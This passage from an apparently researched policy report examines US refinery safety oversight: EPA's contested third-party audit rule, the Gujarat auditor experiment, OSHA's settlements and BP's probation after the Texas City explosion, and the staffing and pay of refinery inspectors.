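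BP also chose and paid the Telos Group, but this consultancy surveyed employees directly at the end of 2004 and learned about the box-ticking. Asking the people who do the work seems to have revealed something that a review of management systems missed.

### The rule that has never applied

EPA has twice tried to make some plants hire outside auditors, and each attempt has run into a change of administration.

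| Date | When a plant would need an outside audit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017, final rule | After one reportable accident | EPA repealed it in December 2019 |
| August 2022, proposal | After two accidents in five years, or after one at a refinery or chemical plant within a mile of another | EPA adopted a broader test |
| March 2024, final rule | After one reportable accident, or if the agency in charge orders it | Compliance date of May 10, 2027 |
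| February 2026, first option | Never, except through enforcement cases | Proposal |
| February 2026, second option | After two accidents in five years, in a program that ends after ten years | Proposal |

The 2017 rule appeared a week before President Trump first took office, and its audit requirement had a compliance date in 2021 or 2022, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. EPA repealed the requirement before then as part of a wider rollback, which it justified by citing security risks, regulatory consistency and cost. The Biden administration restored the requirement in 2024. In March 2025 EPA announced that it was reconsidering the 2024 rule, and the proposal followed in February 2026.

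By August 2026 EPA had received about 31,000 comments and expected to finish the new rule late in the year, according to Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026). It had apparently not finished by early December, so the 2024 text remains in the regulations, but its compliance date is still months away. In nearly ten years of rulemaking, no plant has had to hire an outside auditor because of this requirement.

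Under the 2024 rule, a reportable accident causes deaths, injuries or significant property damage on site, or known harm off site, including an evacuation. The outside audit then replaces the plant's next regular one. EPA had proposed requiring the audit within 12 months of the event that triggered it, but dropped that deadline so that plants could keep their three-year schedule and investigate the accident first.

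Because of this delay, the rule would not have helped at Texas City. The refinery finished an audit in March 2004, and three major accidents there that year killed three workers. Even if one of those accidents had happened after the audit and been reportable, the next audit would not have been due until March 2007, two years after the explosion.

### Who counts as independent

eCFR's *Third-party audits* requires auditors to know EPA's rules, have experience with the type of plant and its processes, and be trained in auditing. They must act impartially, sign a conflict-of-interest statement and gain nothing from the outcome beyond their fee. For two years after the final report, they may not take a job with the company. However, only the audit team's leader and the leader's firm have to meet the independence tests, and refinery employees may join the team.

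The company chooses the auditor, pays the fee and documents that the auditor qualifies. EPA's 2017 rule excluded anyone who had done design, construction, research or consulting work for the company in the previous two years, and it barred auditors from selling the company other services for two years after the audit. EPA dropped both restrictions in 2024 to widen the choice of auditors. Without them, the consulting firm that checked all 1,800 relief valves at BP's Toledo refinery could probably have led an audit there soon afterwards, as long as it could show that it was impartial.

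The 2024 rule does more about follow-up. Auditors must summarize any significant changes between the draft and final reports, which makes it harder for a company to quietly persuade them to soften a finding. The company has 90 days to respond to each finding and set a schedule for corrections. A senior officer must certify the response under penalty of law, and the company must send a copy to its board's audit committee. Under this rule, Texas City's directors would have learned that relief valve calculations were missing. The company must keep the full audit report at the plant, but the rule does not require the auditor to send a copy to EPA.

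Outside auditors could still miss the most dangerous unit because they may audit only a representative sample of processes. EPA's 2022 proposal mentioned an audit of each covered process, but the agency called this an error and kept the existing practice of sampling.

### The dispute over costs and evidence

Industry groups including the American Chemistry Council and the American Petroleum Institute challenged the 2024 rule in court (National Association of Chemical Distributors, *Petition for Review*, 2024). The court has paused the litigation while EPA reconsiders the rule, according to DLA Piper's *EPA proposes rollback of prescriptive Risk Management Program* (2026).

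Opponents who commented on the 2022 proposal called outside audits unnecessary and expensive. Some argued that plants must already investigate any reportable accident, and that an audit would divert effort from that work. Others expected a shortage of qualified auditors, especially under the stricter independence tests of 2017. Supporters answered that companies are biased when they judge themselves, and some wanted outside audits at every plant, even those that had not had an accident.

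EPA also asked whether employees and their representatives (at many refineries, a union) should jointly approve the auditor. One commenter supported this and wanted workers involved in every stage of the audit. Opponents said it would cause delay and involve people without the necessary knowledge. EPA decided not to require joint approval. Operators may know little about audit firms, but they know better than anyone how they start up a unit, so the objection about knowledge is weak in their case.

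The estimated cost of outside audits is small. EPA (2024) put it at $7.5 million a year for all plants together, about 3 percent of the cost of the whole rule. Reportable accidents caused about $540 million in damage a year between 2016 and 2020, or $5.5 million each on average, so the audits would pay for themselves if they prevented two average accidents a year. Repealing the requirement would save the $7.5 million, while the second option in the 2026 proposal would save $1.9 million.

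It is harder to tell whether outside audits prevent accidents. In 2024 EPA argued that plants with one accident are much more likely than others to have another, and its figures support this. Of 801 plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013, 35 percent had another within ten years, whereas only 3 percent of all plants had any accident from 2016 to 2020. The periods differ in length, but that cannot explain most of the gap. In 2026 EPA emphasized the 65 percent that did not have another accident within ten years, and argued that a poor audit at a plant that did not need one could take staff away from real hazards.

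EPA also said in 2026 that it had no data showing that outside audits improve compliance more than a company's own. Its 2022 examples came from voluntary industry schemes and from government programs that it no longer considered comparable. It still believed that some plants audit themselves badly, and that outside audits had clearly helped in individual enforcement settlements, one of which required BP to accept outside experts. The lack of data is a fair objection, but EPA is partly responsible for it, because the agency repealed the 2017 requirement before any plant had to comply.

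The second option is meant to fill this gap. Plants with two accidents in five years would have to hire outside auditors. EPA would collect data for ten years, and the requirement would then expire. EPA would drop the two-year employment ban, partly because it thought the ban might also prevent auditors from doing other work for the company. It would also stop requiring a copy for the board, but keep the 90-day deadline and the officer's certification.

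The agency suggests comparing each plant's accidents before and after its audit. This would probably make the audits look more effective than they are. Plants that have just had two accidents have often been unlucky as well as careless, so on average they will have fewer afterwards even without an audit. The sample would also be small, since only 57 plants had more than one accident between 2019 and 2023. A fairer test would assign outside audits at random among similar plants.

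### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

Economists ran a randomized experiment of this kind on pollution audits in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. The state required certain plants to hire outside auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported bad news could lose the client.

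For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues worked with the regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. One group continued as before. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent technicians repeat the auditors' measurements at a random sample of plants (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors in this group earned more if their readings were accurate.

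Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, the fine solids in chimney smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent did. The new arrangements made auditors about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Plants audited under the new arrangements also cut their pollution by a modest average of about 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the worst polluters cut theirs.

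Because the changes were made together, the experiment cannot show exactly how much each contributed. But it is strong evidence that auditors respond to who hires them and whether anyone checks their work. It also shows that better reports can change what plants do, at least when the reports go to a regulator that can punish the plants.

### Would it work at refineries?

Both groups of plants had outside auditors, so the experiment does not show that outside auditors are better than a company's own staff. In the group with the false readings, plants chose and paid their auditors, as they would under EPA's 2024 rule. The rule adds conflict-of-interest statements and penalties for false certification, but it has no random assignment, central payment or back-checks. The results are therefore a warning about hiring arrangements like EPA's, and they also apply to outside reviews of AI developers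 if the developer picks the reviewer.

Two differences limit how far the results apply to refineries. A technician can check a smoke reading by measuring the chimney again, but competent engineers can honestly disagree about whether a hazard analysis was good enough. Pollution also occurs every day, so the researchers could measure a change within two years, whereas major refinery accidents are too rare for that.

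The auditors in Gujarat reported false numbers, while BP's auditors reported real problems but did not look closely enough at the right unit. Paying auditors from a central fund would not give them more than a week or make a refinery act on their findings. Random assignment would also be difficult, because few people know refinery processes well enough to audit them, and many of those who do have worked for the companies.

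Some parts of a refinery audit could still use back-checks. A second team could recalculate the size of a relief valve, test an alarm that the first team had passed, or compare startup records with the written procedure. At Texas City, comparing the records with the procedure could have exposed the overfilled tower.

A back-check on the pipe that burst at Richmond would probably have confirmed Chevron's readings, since nothing suggests they were false. An auditor would have had to question where Chevron took its measurements to find the thin section, as the company's own metallurgists had already done.

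## Did record penalties change BP's conduct?

BP faced nearly every sanction US law offers for process safety failures at its Texas City refinery. Between 2005 and 2012, OSHA fined the company a record sum, sent inspectors back, charged it daily penalties for unfinished work and made it pay for outside experts to check its repairs. OSHA's three settlements over the refinery totaled $85 million. Federal prosecutors also obtained a felony conviction and three years' probation. BP eventually corrected the violations to OSHA's satisfaction, but about two and a half years later than OSHA thought BP had promised.

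### The settlement of 2005

On September 22, 2005, six months after the explosion, BP agreed in its *Settlement Agreement* with OSHA to pay $21,361,500, without admitting any violation. The main citation had 301 items, and BP declared that it had already corrected 288 of them by moving the trailers or shutting down the unit that exploded. The agreement could still change BP's conduct only through the company's promises about the rest of the refinery.

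BP had to hire an outside firm to audit its whole process safety program. BP nominated the firm, and OSHA could refuse it. The auditor had to rank its recommendations by how imminent the danger was. BP then had to carry out "all feasible recommendations", or explain in writing within 30 days why it would not and what it would do instead. It also had to hire an expert on communication within the refinery, and send OSHA its injury logs and its reports of process accidents and near misses every six months for three years.

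If BP broke any of these promises, OSHA could treat it as a failure to abate, which carries a daily penalty. The agreement would last at most four years, until September 22, 2009, but it did not say when BP had to finish carrying out each recommendation, and OSHA and BP later disagreed about this.

AcuTech, a safety consultancy, audited the refinery in 2006 and delivered its final report in February 2008. It checked conditions there only once, according to the federal judge in the criminal case, *United States v. BP Products North America Inc.* (Rosenthal, 2009). Its later reports relied on what BP told it about progress. AcuTech also did not examine whether each relief valve was the right size and opened at the right pressure, although the settlement listed the adequacy of pressure relief as a subject to cover.

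### A felony under a pollution law

Prosecutors could not have charged the deaths at Texas City as a felony under OSHA's own statute, because a first conviction carries a maximum of six months in prison and federal felonies generally carry a maximum of more than a year. They have little reason to spend years on a complex industrial accident for a misdemeanor.

In this case prosecutors used the Clean Air Act, which makes it a felony to knowingly violate EPA's RMP rule, whether or not anyone dies. The same conduct can therefore be a felony under the RMP rule but at most a misdemeanor under the very similar PSM standard. In 2008 Hershey Creamery Company pleaded guilty to the same felony over its handling of ammonia at two sites where nobody had died, and agreed to a $100,000 fine and a year's probation.

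In a plea agreement signed in October 2007, BP admitted that it had knowingly failed to establish and carry out written procedures for keeping equipment sound, and had knowingly failed to warn the contractors in the trailers of the danger. It also admitted letting the startup go ahead knowing that nobody had properly inspected the alarms. BP received a $50 million fine and three years' probation, during which it had to comply with the 2005 OSHA settlement and with an order from Texas's environmental regulator about its flares.

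BP's $50 million fine was apparently the largest criminal penalty for a fatal industrial accident, but many of the victims thought it far too small. A company convicted of a felony normally faces a maximum fine of $500,000. A court can go up to twice what the company gained or the victims lost, unless calculating that amount would complicate the sentencing too much. Prosecutors based BP's fine on an estimate of its savings. Victims argued for as much as $3.2 billion, roughly triple the refinery's profits in the year before the explosion, according to ABA Journal's *BP Pleads Guilty in Texas Refinery Explosion That Killed 15*.

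Rosenthal thought that if she rejected the deal, disputes over causation could well leave the government with only $500,000. She also considered that BP had paid more than $1.6 billion to settle about 4,000 civil claims. That is 32 times the criminal fine and almost 19 times the total OSHA collected in its three settlements, so private lawsuits were by far the most expensive consequence of the accident.

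### The victims' challenge

Prosecutors had negotiated the plea in secret, under a court order that barred them from telling the victims until both sides had signed. In May 2008 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *In re Dean* that this violated the Crime Victims' Rights Act. The judges reasoned that there were fewer than 200 victims and the government could easily have reached them all. They nevertheless let the plea go forward, because the trial judge could still hear the victims before deciding whether to accept it.

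The victims then argued that BP was already breaking the OSHA settlement, and that the court should reject a plea without an independent monitor. Their expert, Michael Sawyer, said that when BP reported an item as "closed", it often meant only that BP had written a plan to deal with it. Some of his other evidence was selective. For example, he complained that BP had dealt with only 6 of 112 high-risk relief valves, but left out that BP was due to deal with 31 more before restarting their units and had projects under way on the other 80 or so.

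Rosenthal accepted the plea on March 12, 2009. She found that BP was complying with the settlement and that OSHA, which met with the refinery's managers every month, was enforcing it effectively. A court-appointed monitor would report to a judge who lacked the expertise to settle technical disputes. Seven months later, OSHA accused BP of 270 failures to comply with that settlement.

The criminal case had already given OSHA some leverage. After OSHA noticed the gap in AcuTech's audit, the government warned BP that noncompliance would threaten the plea bargain. On January 16, 2008, BP told OSHA that it would hire another consultant to test the engineering of its relief systems, concentrating on two units. The warning was probably not BP's only reason. Two days earlier, a vessel at the refinery had burst under excess pressure and killed a BP employee.

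### How OSHA reached $87 million

Inspectors returned to Texas City in May 2009 and stayed for almost six months. By July OSHA had concluded that BP was not complying and had told the Justice Department, according to Truthout's *DOJ Refuses to Revoke BP's Probation Over Safety Violations*. In August it warned the refinery's manager in writing that BP had until late September. On October 29 it issued notices for 709 alleged violations, with the penalties that OSHA's *Fact Sheet on BP 2009 Monitoring Inspection* sets out:

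| What OSHA alleged | Kind of violation | Number | Penalty each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP had not put the industry standard for safety instruments into effect | Failure to abate | 242 | $210,000 | $50,820,000 |
| BP had not done the required relief studies | Failure to abate | 28 | $210,000 | $5,880,000 |
| Relief devices were deficient | Willful | 411 | $70,000 | $28,770,000 |
| Operating procedures lacked limits | Willful | 28 | $70,000 | $1,960,000 |
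| Total | | 709 | | $87,430,000 |

The safety instruments in the first row are sensors and controls that detect a dangerous condition and automatically make the process safe or shut it down. The unit that exploded in 2005 had no such system. In 2006 AcuTech recommended that the refinery adopt ISA 84, the industry's standard for these instruments.

Each failure to abate cost BP $210,000 because OSHA multiplied the maximum daily penalty of $7,000 by 30 days. According to OSHA's *Notice of Failure to Abate Alleged Violation* (2009), the 30 days began on September 22, 2009, the day the settlement expired. The daily penalty therefore did not punish slow progress during the previous four years. It also stopped growing after 30 days, when BP had an incentive to finish the work quickly but had not yet finished.

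The total was large mainly because of how OSHA counted. The 270 notices alleged violations of only two provisions of the settlement. With one notice per provision, the daily penalties would have been $420,000, but OSHA issued a separate notice for each instance. For example, it issued 28 notices for relief studies missing in 28 process units. OSHA's lawyers soon found that 29 of the notices on safety instruments were duplicates, which reduced the penalties for failures to abate from $56.7 million to $50.6 million.

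OSHA had approved the auditor, received its reports and met the managers monthly, yet as late as the plea hearings it had found no evidence that BP was violating the settlement. Inspectors who later spent months at the refinery identified hundreds of relief devices that they thought deficient. But the inspection came at the very end of the four years, too late for BP to correct what they found before the deadline.

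### BP's side of the dispute

BP contested every notice. The company said it had spent more than $1 billion on safety and infrastructure at the refinery between 2005 and 2009, and had completed about 660 required actions and recommendations by the deadline. BP (2012) said the dispute concerned five of them, which involved pressure losses in the pipes leading to relief valves and the installation of safety control systems. BP's count of five and OSHA's count of 270 can both be correct, because one action might apply to dozens of places in the refinery.

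The day before the settlement expired, BP petitioned OSHA to clarify what it still had to do and by when. OSHA refused on October 15 and issued the notices two weeks later. Keith Casey, the refinery's manager, complained that OSHA had acted before the review commission could consider the matter, as Dittrick (2009) reported in *OSHA fines BP $87.4 million in Texas City aftermath*.

BP had a reasonable argument about the safety instruments. AcuTech's final report included a timetable for upgrading the refinery's control systems by the end of 2012. Rosenthal had noted in March 2009 that the settlement set no time frame for carrying out recommendations and that OSHA considered this timetable reasonable. In October OSHA nevertheless fined BP for not putting the instrument standard into effect by September. OSHA could reply that a four-year agreement made little sense if the most important work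 could wait until after it ended. The petition also suggests that BP knew the September date might be binding.

BP's argument was weaker on the relief studies. The settlement had explicitly required them, and even Rosenthal, who rejected the victims' other complaints about compliance, agreed that AcuTech's audit had not met this requirement. But only 28 of the 270 notices concerned relief studies. Nearly 90 percent of the proposed daily penalties were for the safety instruments, where OSHA's case was less certain. Most of this uncertainty would have been avoided if the 2005 settlement had set a date for each major task.

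### The settlement of 2010

In August 2010, shortly before a scheduled hearing, BP agreed to pay the whole $50.6 million and to set aside at least $500 million for the work, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *BP to pay $50.6 million to resolve US Labor Department litigation*. BP again denied any violation, but Barab, by then OSHA's deputy head, told Truthout that by settling, BP had admitted breaking the first agreement.

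OSHA's *Stipulation and Agreement* (2010) corrected several weaknesses of the old terms. It set schedules for evaluating relief systems and analyzing hazards, and strict rules for protecting workers until permanent repairs were made. BP had to use layer of protection analysis, in which one "credit" stands for a safeguard that makes an accident about ten times less likely. If an analysis found a hazard that needed three or more credits, a thousandfold reduction, BP had to tell OSHA within 24 hours of confirming it and start work on temporary protection within 72 hours. It then had 90 days to reduce the danger to the level of a two-credit hazard. If it could not, it had to shut the process down, unless OSHA accepted another plan.

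These deadlines were far more exact than anything in the PSM standard. They would have helped with the thinning pipe at Richmond, but only if an analysis had identified it as a serious hazard.

BP also had to pay for outside experts to verify the work. BP nominated the experts, but OSHA could reject its choices. The experts sent their reports to OSHA, BP and the union at the same time. They checked a random tenth of the relief system files and hazard analyses, and every hazard that needed three or more credits. This is closer to the back-checks in the Gujarat experiment than anything in EPA's rule on outside audits is. BP had to give the agreement's deadlines "significant weight" in the refinery manager's pay, whereas the old bonus plan had emphasized costs.

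The agreement was less strict about the final repairs. BP had until February 2012 to propose dates for correcting relief valves and installing the remaining safety instruments. If it missed those dates, OSHA could issue an ordinary citation but could not impose daily penalties again. David Perry, a lawyer for some of the victims, told Truthout that the agreement had "holes you can drive a truck through." Barab replied that OSHA could still go to court or end the agreement, though the agreement required negotiation and mediation first.

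### The settlement of 2012

The 439 willful citations took until July 2012 to resolve, and most of them did not survive as OSHA had written them. BP paid $13 million, about 42 percent of the proposed $30.7 million. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* gives the breakdown:

| Outcome | Original citations |
|---|---|
| BP accepted them as willful | 57 |
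| BP accepted them as serious | 31 |
| Regrouped as 34 repeat citations | 61 |
| Regrouped as 92 citations with no classification | 150 |
| OSHA withdrew them | 110 |
| Still in dispute | 30 |

OSHA withdrew a quarter of the citations because BP produced documents, checked by OSHA and the outside experts, showing that the equipment met accepted practice, was out of service or was not covered by the standard. The $87 million in penalties OSHA announced in 2009 was therefore a poor guide to how many violations it could prove. BP paid $63.6 million for the 2009 notices, nearly four-fifths of it for failures to abate. Those penalties were reduced much less than the others, probably in part because BP had agreed in 2005 to be bound by the settlement's terms.

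### What probation added

Probation was meant to give OSHA's settlement more force. If BP broke the settlement, prosecutors could go back to Rosenthal and would only have to show that a breach was more likely than not. She could then lengthen the probation, appoint a monitor or sentence BP again. The 2009 notices gave prosecutors an obvious occasion to use this power.

In January 2010 the Justice Department warned BP that it might ask the court to extend or revoke the company's probation if BP did not satisfy OSHA. The victims' lawyers pressed for revocation. But in September, after the new settlement, the prosecutor Daniel Dooher wrote to Rosenthal that the department would seek neither an extension nor revocation. The department treated the new agreement as a condition of probation, and BP had until March 12, 2012, the last day of its probation, to meet the agreement's requirements.

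Truthout pointed out that Rosenthal's judgment gave BP until the end of probation to finish the work required by the Texas regulator's order, but made no such allowance for OSHA's settlement. The Justice Department and BP had in effect moved the settlement's deadline after BP had allegedly missed it.

The department had some reason not to seek revocation of BP's probation, because it would have had to prove a breach of an agreement with no clear dates, before a judge who had recently found BP in compliance. Extending the probation would have been a more modest step. The law allows up to five years, so the department could have asked to keep the threat of revocation in place until 2014, while BP made its last repairs.

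BP's probation ended on schedule. The Justice Department said BP had met its obligations and regarded the 439 willful citations, which were still unresolved, as separate from the criminal case, according to ProPublica's *Feds Let BP Off Probation Despite Pending Safety Violations*. OSHA told ProPublica that it could not provide BP's quarterly progress reports or say how many violations BP had corrected, so outsiders could not check the department's claim at the time. Four months later, OSHA announced that its inspections had confirmed BP had corrected all the failures to abate.

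The threat of revocation may still have helped bring about the 2010 settlement. BP paid the daily penalties in full, which is unusual, and losing the hearing would have given the victims' lawyers a much stronger case for revocation. But this is an inference from the timing. The explosion of the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which killed 11 people in April 2010, had also given BP strong reasons to settle its other disputes with the government.

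### Changes at the refinery

BP did make the refinery safer in important ways. The vapor in the 2005 explosion came from a blowdown stack, and by February 2008 BP had cut the number of these stacks in service from 12 to one, which handled only lower-risk material. But BP started this work within days of the explosion, before OSHA fined it or prosecutors charged it. The accident and the lawsuits that followed would have given BP reason to do much of this work anyway.

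The fines were small for a company of BP's size. EPA put BP's annual revenue at $239 billion in 2010, so the $50.6 million penalty equaled less than two hours of sales. Barab acknowledged that OSHA could not fine BP enough to affect its profits. The $500 million that BP had to set aside was about ten times the penalty, and the shutdown rule could have stopped a unit's entire output. The penalties probably mattered most as a way to get BP to make these commitments.

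Four more workers died at the refinery while the 2005 settlement was in force. A contractor's employee was crushed between a lift and a pipe rack in 2006, another was electrocuted while working on a light in 2007, and a front-end loader killed a third in October 2008. Only William Gracia, a BP employee, died in a process accident. During a startup in January 2008, a 500-pound lid blew off a water filtration vessel with defective bolts and killed him. BP agreed to correct six violations and pay $28,000.

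OSHA's timeline lists no deaths between October 2008 and July 2012, but this is weak evidence of improvement because fatal process accidents are rare. In 2010 the refinery released toxic chemicals for 40 days, according to ISHN's *Despite earlier warnings, Justice Dept. won't revoke BP's probation* (2010). Texas's environmental regulator alleged that BP had broken the terms of its probation, and BP settled that case in late 2011.

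There is also little sign that the first record fine quickly changed BP's other refineries. In 2006 OSHA fined the company $2.4 million over its Toledo refinery for problems similar to those at Texas City, including people working in vulnerable buildings among the process units. Some of those conditions may have predated the 2005 settlement, so the case mainly shows that the Texas City fine did not lead BP to correct similar hazards elsewhere before inspectors arrived.

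BP announced in 2011 that it would sell the Texas City refinery, and Marathon Petroleum took it over in February 2013, a month after BP's deadline for correcting the last of the settled violations. So no one can know whether BP would have kept up the improvements after the outside experts left and its probation ended. The 2010 agreement would have bound anyone who bought the refinery during its term, but it expired in March 2012.

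## Do regulators have the people to inspect a refinery?

OSHA's 2009 inspection of the Texas City refinery took almost six months. Few refineries have ever had that much attention. Inspections like this need people who understand refinery equipment, and those people can usually earn far more working for a refinery.

### OSHA's record before 2005

OSHA's 1992 instructions for enforcing the PSM standard made the open-ended PQV inspection the main tool. Each of the agency's ten regions had to nominate five plants a year, 50 in total, from eight industries with many accidents, including oil refining. Those industries had about 2,800 plants. According to the CSB, federal OSHA carried out nine planned PQV inspections in them from 1995 to March 2005, none at a refinery. The region that includes Texas had the most refineries, 51, but only two of the nine inspections took place there.

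States with their own safety agencies did 48 planned PQV inspections over the same period, six of them at refineries. Federal inspectors also made 21 unplanned PQV inspections at refineries, but these followed accidents, complaints or referrals and were usually shorter and narrower.

OSHA's records list ten deaths at the Texas City refinery in the 20 years before the explosion, and BP's own documents list 11. In that time OSHA made one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998, as part of a local program. Over the 20 years it cited the refinery for three willful and 82 serious violations, proposed $270,255 in penalties and collected $77,860, or less than $4,000 a year. That total leaves out a case over a September 2004 accident that killed two workers, which OSHA settled only after the explosion. EPA had never made a planned audit of the refinery's risk management plan.

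In 1992 OSHA cited a blowdown drum at the Texas City refinery as unsafe and recommended connecting it to a flare. Thirteen years later, a similar drum there still vented to the open air, and that hazard killed 15 people when the unit exploded. Inspectors could evidently recognize the danger when they looked at the right equipment.

### Why inspectors went elsewhere

OSHA puts planned inspections last, after imminent dangers, deaths, complaints, referrals and follow-up visits, so they get whatever staff time is left. Choosing sites by injury rate then pushed refineries further down the list. After the Phillips explosion of 1989, OSHA had promised to consider the risk of catastrophe when it set priorities for the petrochemical industry. But during the 1990s it began collecting injury data from individual worksites and could send inspectors to those with the worst rates. The CSB thought this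 probably gave injury rates more weight. Texas City, which had a low injury rate, would seldom have been selected.

Better targeting would not have been enough. Refining was on the PQV program's own list of industries, and OSHA still inspected no refineries. The shortage of qualified people probably mattered at least as much. An official in OSHA's Houston South office told the CSB that the office had the country's only fully trained and experienced process safety team, with three or four inspectors. A limited number of others elsewhere were qualified to do PQV inspections. This is one official's account, and OSHA supplied no figures to check it against.

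The National Transportation Safety Board had already raised the problem in 2002, while investigating a release from a railroad tank car that killed three workers at a chemical plant in Riverview, Michigan. The state had two process safety inspectors for 2,800 plants with catastrophic chemical risks.

### Other regulators

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) looked for better models in 2007 and again after the Richmond fire. The later figures come from its 2014 report, which also compared pay.

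| Regulator | Inspectors | Plants to cover | Time at a refinery | Pay in 2011 or 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contra Costa County, California | 5 engineers (2007 and 2013) | 48 in 2007, about 45 in 2013 | One audit every three years | $96,875 on average |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | 105 (2007) | All major hazard sites, including nine refineries | 80 to 150 days a year | $85,806 to $102,344 for onshore specialists |
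| Cal/OSHA's process safety unit | 7 (2012) | About 1,700, including 14 refineries | 150 hours at Richmond from 2006 to August 2012 | $100,536 on average |
| EPA's regional office for California and nearby states | 4 full-time, 2 part-time (2013) | About 1,100 | Two or three days on one process, about every three years | $125,000 on average |

If the British figure for time counts days of one inspector's work, each British refinery received roughly 640 to 1,200 hours of inspection a year. OSHA spent a similar amount of time on an average inspection in its refinery campaign, but it planned to visit each refinery only once. The number of British inspectors is less certain, because the 2014 report gives the same figure, 105, for inspectors of offshore oil and gas installations.

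Contra Costa County had about ten plants per engineer, while Cal/OSHA's unit had more than 240 per inspector. Only one person in the Cal/OSHA unit had a technical background, a degree in chemical engineering. California had declined to join OSHA's refinery campaign, saying it already had this specialized unit. Yet the unit's three planned inspections at Richmond in the six and a half years before the fire took 150 hours in total and produced no citations. In 2007 the CSB had reported that California inspected every refinery annually, so either inspections became less frequent or the report overstated them.

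### What inspectors missed at Richmond

All three agencies with authority over the refinery's process safety sent inspectors there in the three years before the fire. In 2010 EPA's inspectors concentrated on damage from hot hydrogen, because it had ruptured a heat exchanger at a Tesoro refinery in Washington State that April, killing seven workers. That focus was sensible, but the Richmond pipe was thinning for a different reason.

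The county's engineers audited the refinery in February 2011. They could order the company to correct violations, and they could also suggest improvements that the law did not require. Their suggestions depended on what each engineer knew, and they told the board that they did not make enough of them. Two of the five engineers had worked at a refinery. The board found no mention of sulfidation corrosion in their audit.

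Cal/OSHA came closest to the problem in November 2011, when it investigated a complaint about the refinery's lubricating oil plant, which received material from the crude unit where the pipe later burst. Employees told inspectors that they were finding more corrosion and that managers ignored their concerns. According to the board, one said that anyone who raised an issue a couple of times "got labeled a pest". Cal/OSHA issued no citations, and the board found no sign that it followed up. After the fire, Chevron found significant sulfidation corrosion in that plant too and replaced piping and equipment.

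More inspectors might not have changed this, because the complaint had already brought inspectors to the refinery. They would have needed to know enough about corrosion to ask for measurements from other units.

### Pay and who provides it

In 2012 the Chevron employees who would deal with an inspector earned $187,630 on average. Cal/OSHA's inspectors earned 46 percent less, the county's engineers 48 percent less and EPA's inspectors 33 percent less, not counting bonuses or benefits. Any agency that has to judge the work of better-paid specialists, including an AI regulator, faces the same difficulty.

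Low pay makes it hard to recruit, and the county had been unable to fill one engineering post for more than three years. Fees from industry covered most of the county program's costs, but the engineers' salaries came out of the county's general fund, so their pay fell when the county cut its budget.

Pay does not explain everything, though. Britain's onshore specialists earned about as much as Cal/OSHA's inspectors at the exchange rate of the time. However, living in California is expensive, and the British agency paid its offshore inspectors more.

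The US government has also built a strong technical inspectorate for the nuclear industry, at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission must by law recover at least 90 percent of its budget from the companies it regulates. Its new inspectors need a degree in engineering or a relevant science and spend about two years on courses, assessments and control room simulators. Many of its technical staff earn the top salaries on the ordinary federal pay scale.

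After the Richmond fire, California's 2013–14 budget allowed the state to charge refineries a fee to pay for at least 15 new posts in its process safety unit. The unit grew from 10 positions to 26, and the money also paid for 11 weeks of advanced technical training for refinery inspectors, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *California Agency Releases Status Report on PSM Oversight* (2015). The state did not lift its cap on inspectors' salaries.

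New positions only help if the state can fill them. The California State Auditor reported in July 2025 that 32 percent of Cal/OSHA's posts were vacant in the 2023–24 fiscal year. KQED reported that, because of the shortage, inspectors skipped worksite visits even when managers agreed they were probably warranted. ISHN's *What Happened to Cal/OSHA* (2026) reports 288 inspectors and 95 vacancies in January 2026. If the 288 includes vacant posts, a third were empty. The state also cut $16 million from the agency's enforcement budget for 2025–26. These figures cover the whole agency, and the refinery inspectors, who are funded separately, may be better off.

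### Training OSHA's inspectors

In 2007 the CSB recommended that OSHA identify the plants at greatest risk, inspect them comprehensively, build up a group of highly trained and experienced inspectors, and offer more training. OSHA's refinery campaign began less than three months later.

The campaign's rules sorted inspectors into levels and required every team to have a leader and at least one Level 1 member, who could be the same person. Level 1 inspectors needed two courses on chemical plants and experience in the field, which could come from working in the industry. Level 2 inspectors needed the same courses and two years of inspection experience of any kind. Level 3 inspectors had less training, worked under supervision and could check only subjects such as contractors and hot work permits. Team leaders had to take an advanced course, but their experience could come from leading large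 inspections in other industries.

OSHA tightened these rules in January 2017. To lead an inspection, a person now needs three courses and must have taken part in six earlier process safety inspections. Even an engineer who joins OSHA after 20 years at a refinery must meet the six-inspection requirement. Existing Level 1 inspectors who had already led a process safety inspection were exempt, and a Level 1 inspector may carry out an inspection alone.

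### Did OSHA earn the closure?

The Chemical Safety Board closed its recommendation on September 17, 2019, with the status "Acceptable Alternative Action". Its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2019) cites OSHA's evidence that the agency had trained 411 federal and 293 state employees in process safety and had added two advanced courses to the two it offered in 2007.

OSHA did what the board had asked on training courses, but the evidence on experienced inspectors is weaker. Federal employees on the list had taken an average of two courses, and leading an inspection requires three. Since everyone on the list had presumably taken at least one, no more than about half could have taken three. The total also includes staff who advise employers rather than inspect them. The board did not report how many people had the six inspections needed to lead a team, which would have been the most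 useful number.

OSHA did not do the other two things the way the board had asked. It uses EPA's data to find plants that the standard covers, but then chooses among them at random, not by risk. It also replaced comprehensive inspections with short lists of questions, which it calls a "gap analysis". As recently as 2014, the board said it wanted "a permanent, ongoing planned comprehensive inspections program".

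The Chemical Safety Board would have been more accurate to close the part of its recommendation about training and leave the part about comprehensive inspections open. It had asked for more inspectors so that OSHA would not have to choose between short inspections and thorough ones. OSHA could fairly answer that it had tried comprehensive inspections and managed nine in ten years. Barab, its deputy head, said in October 2010 that limited resources prevented the agency from making even the refinery campaign permanent. Short inspections are better than none, and the board's wording acknowledged that OSHA had chosen a different method.

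### The Chemical Safety Board's own survival

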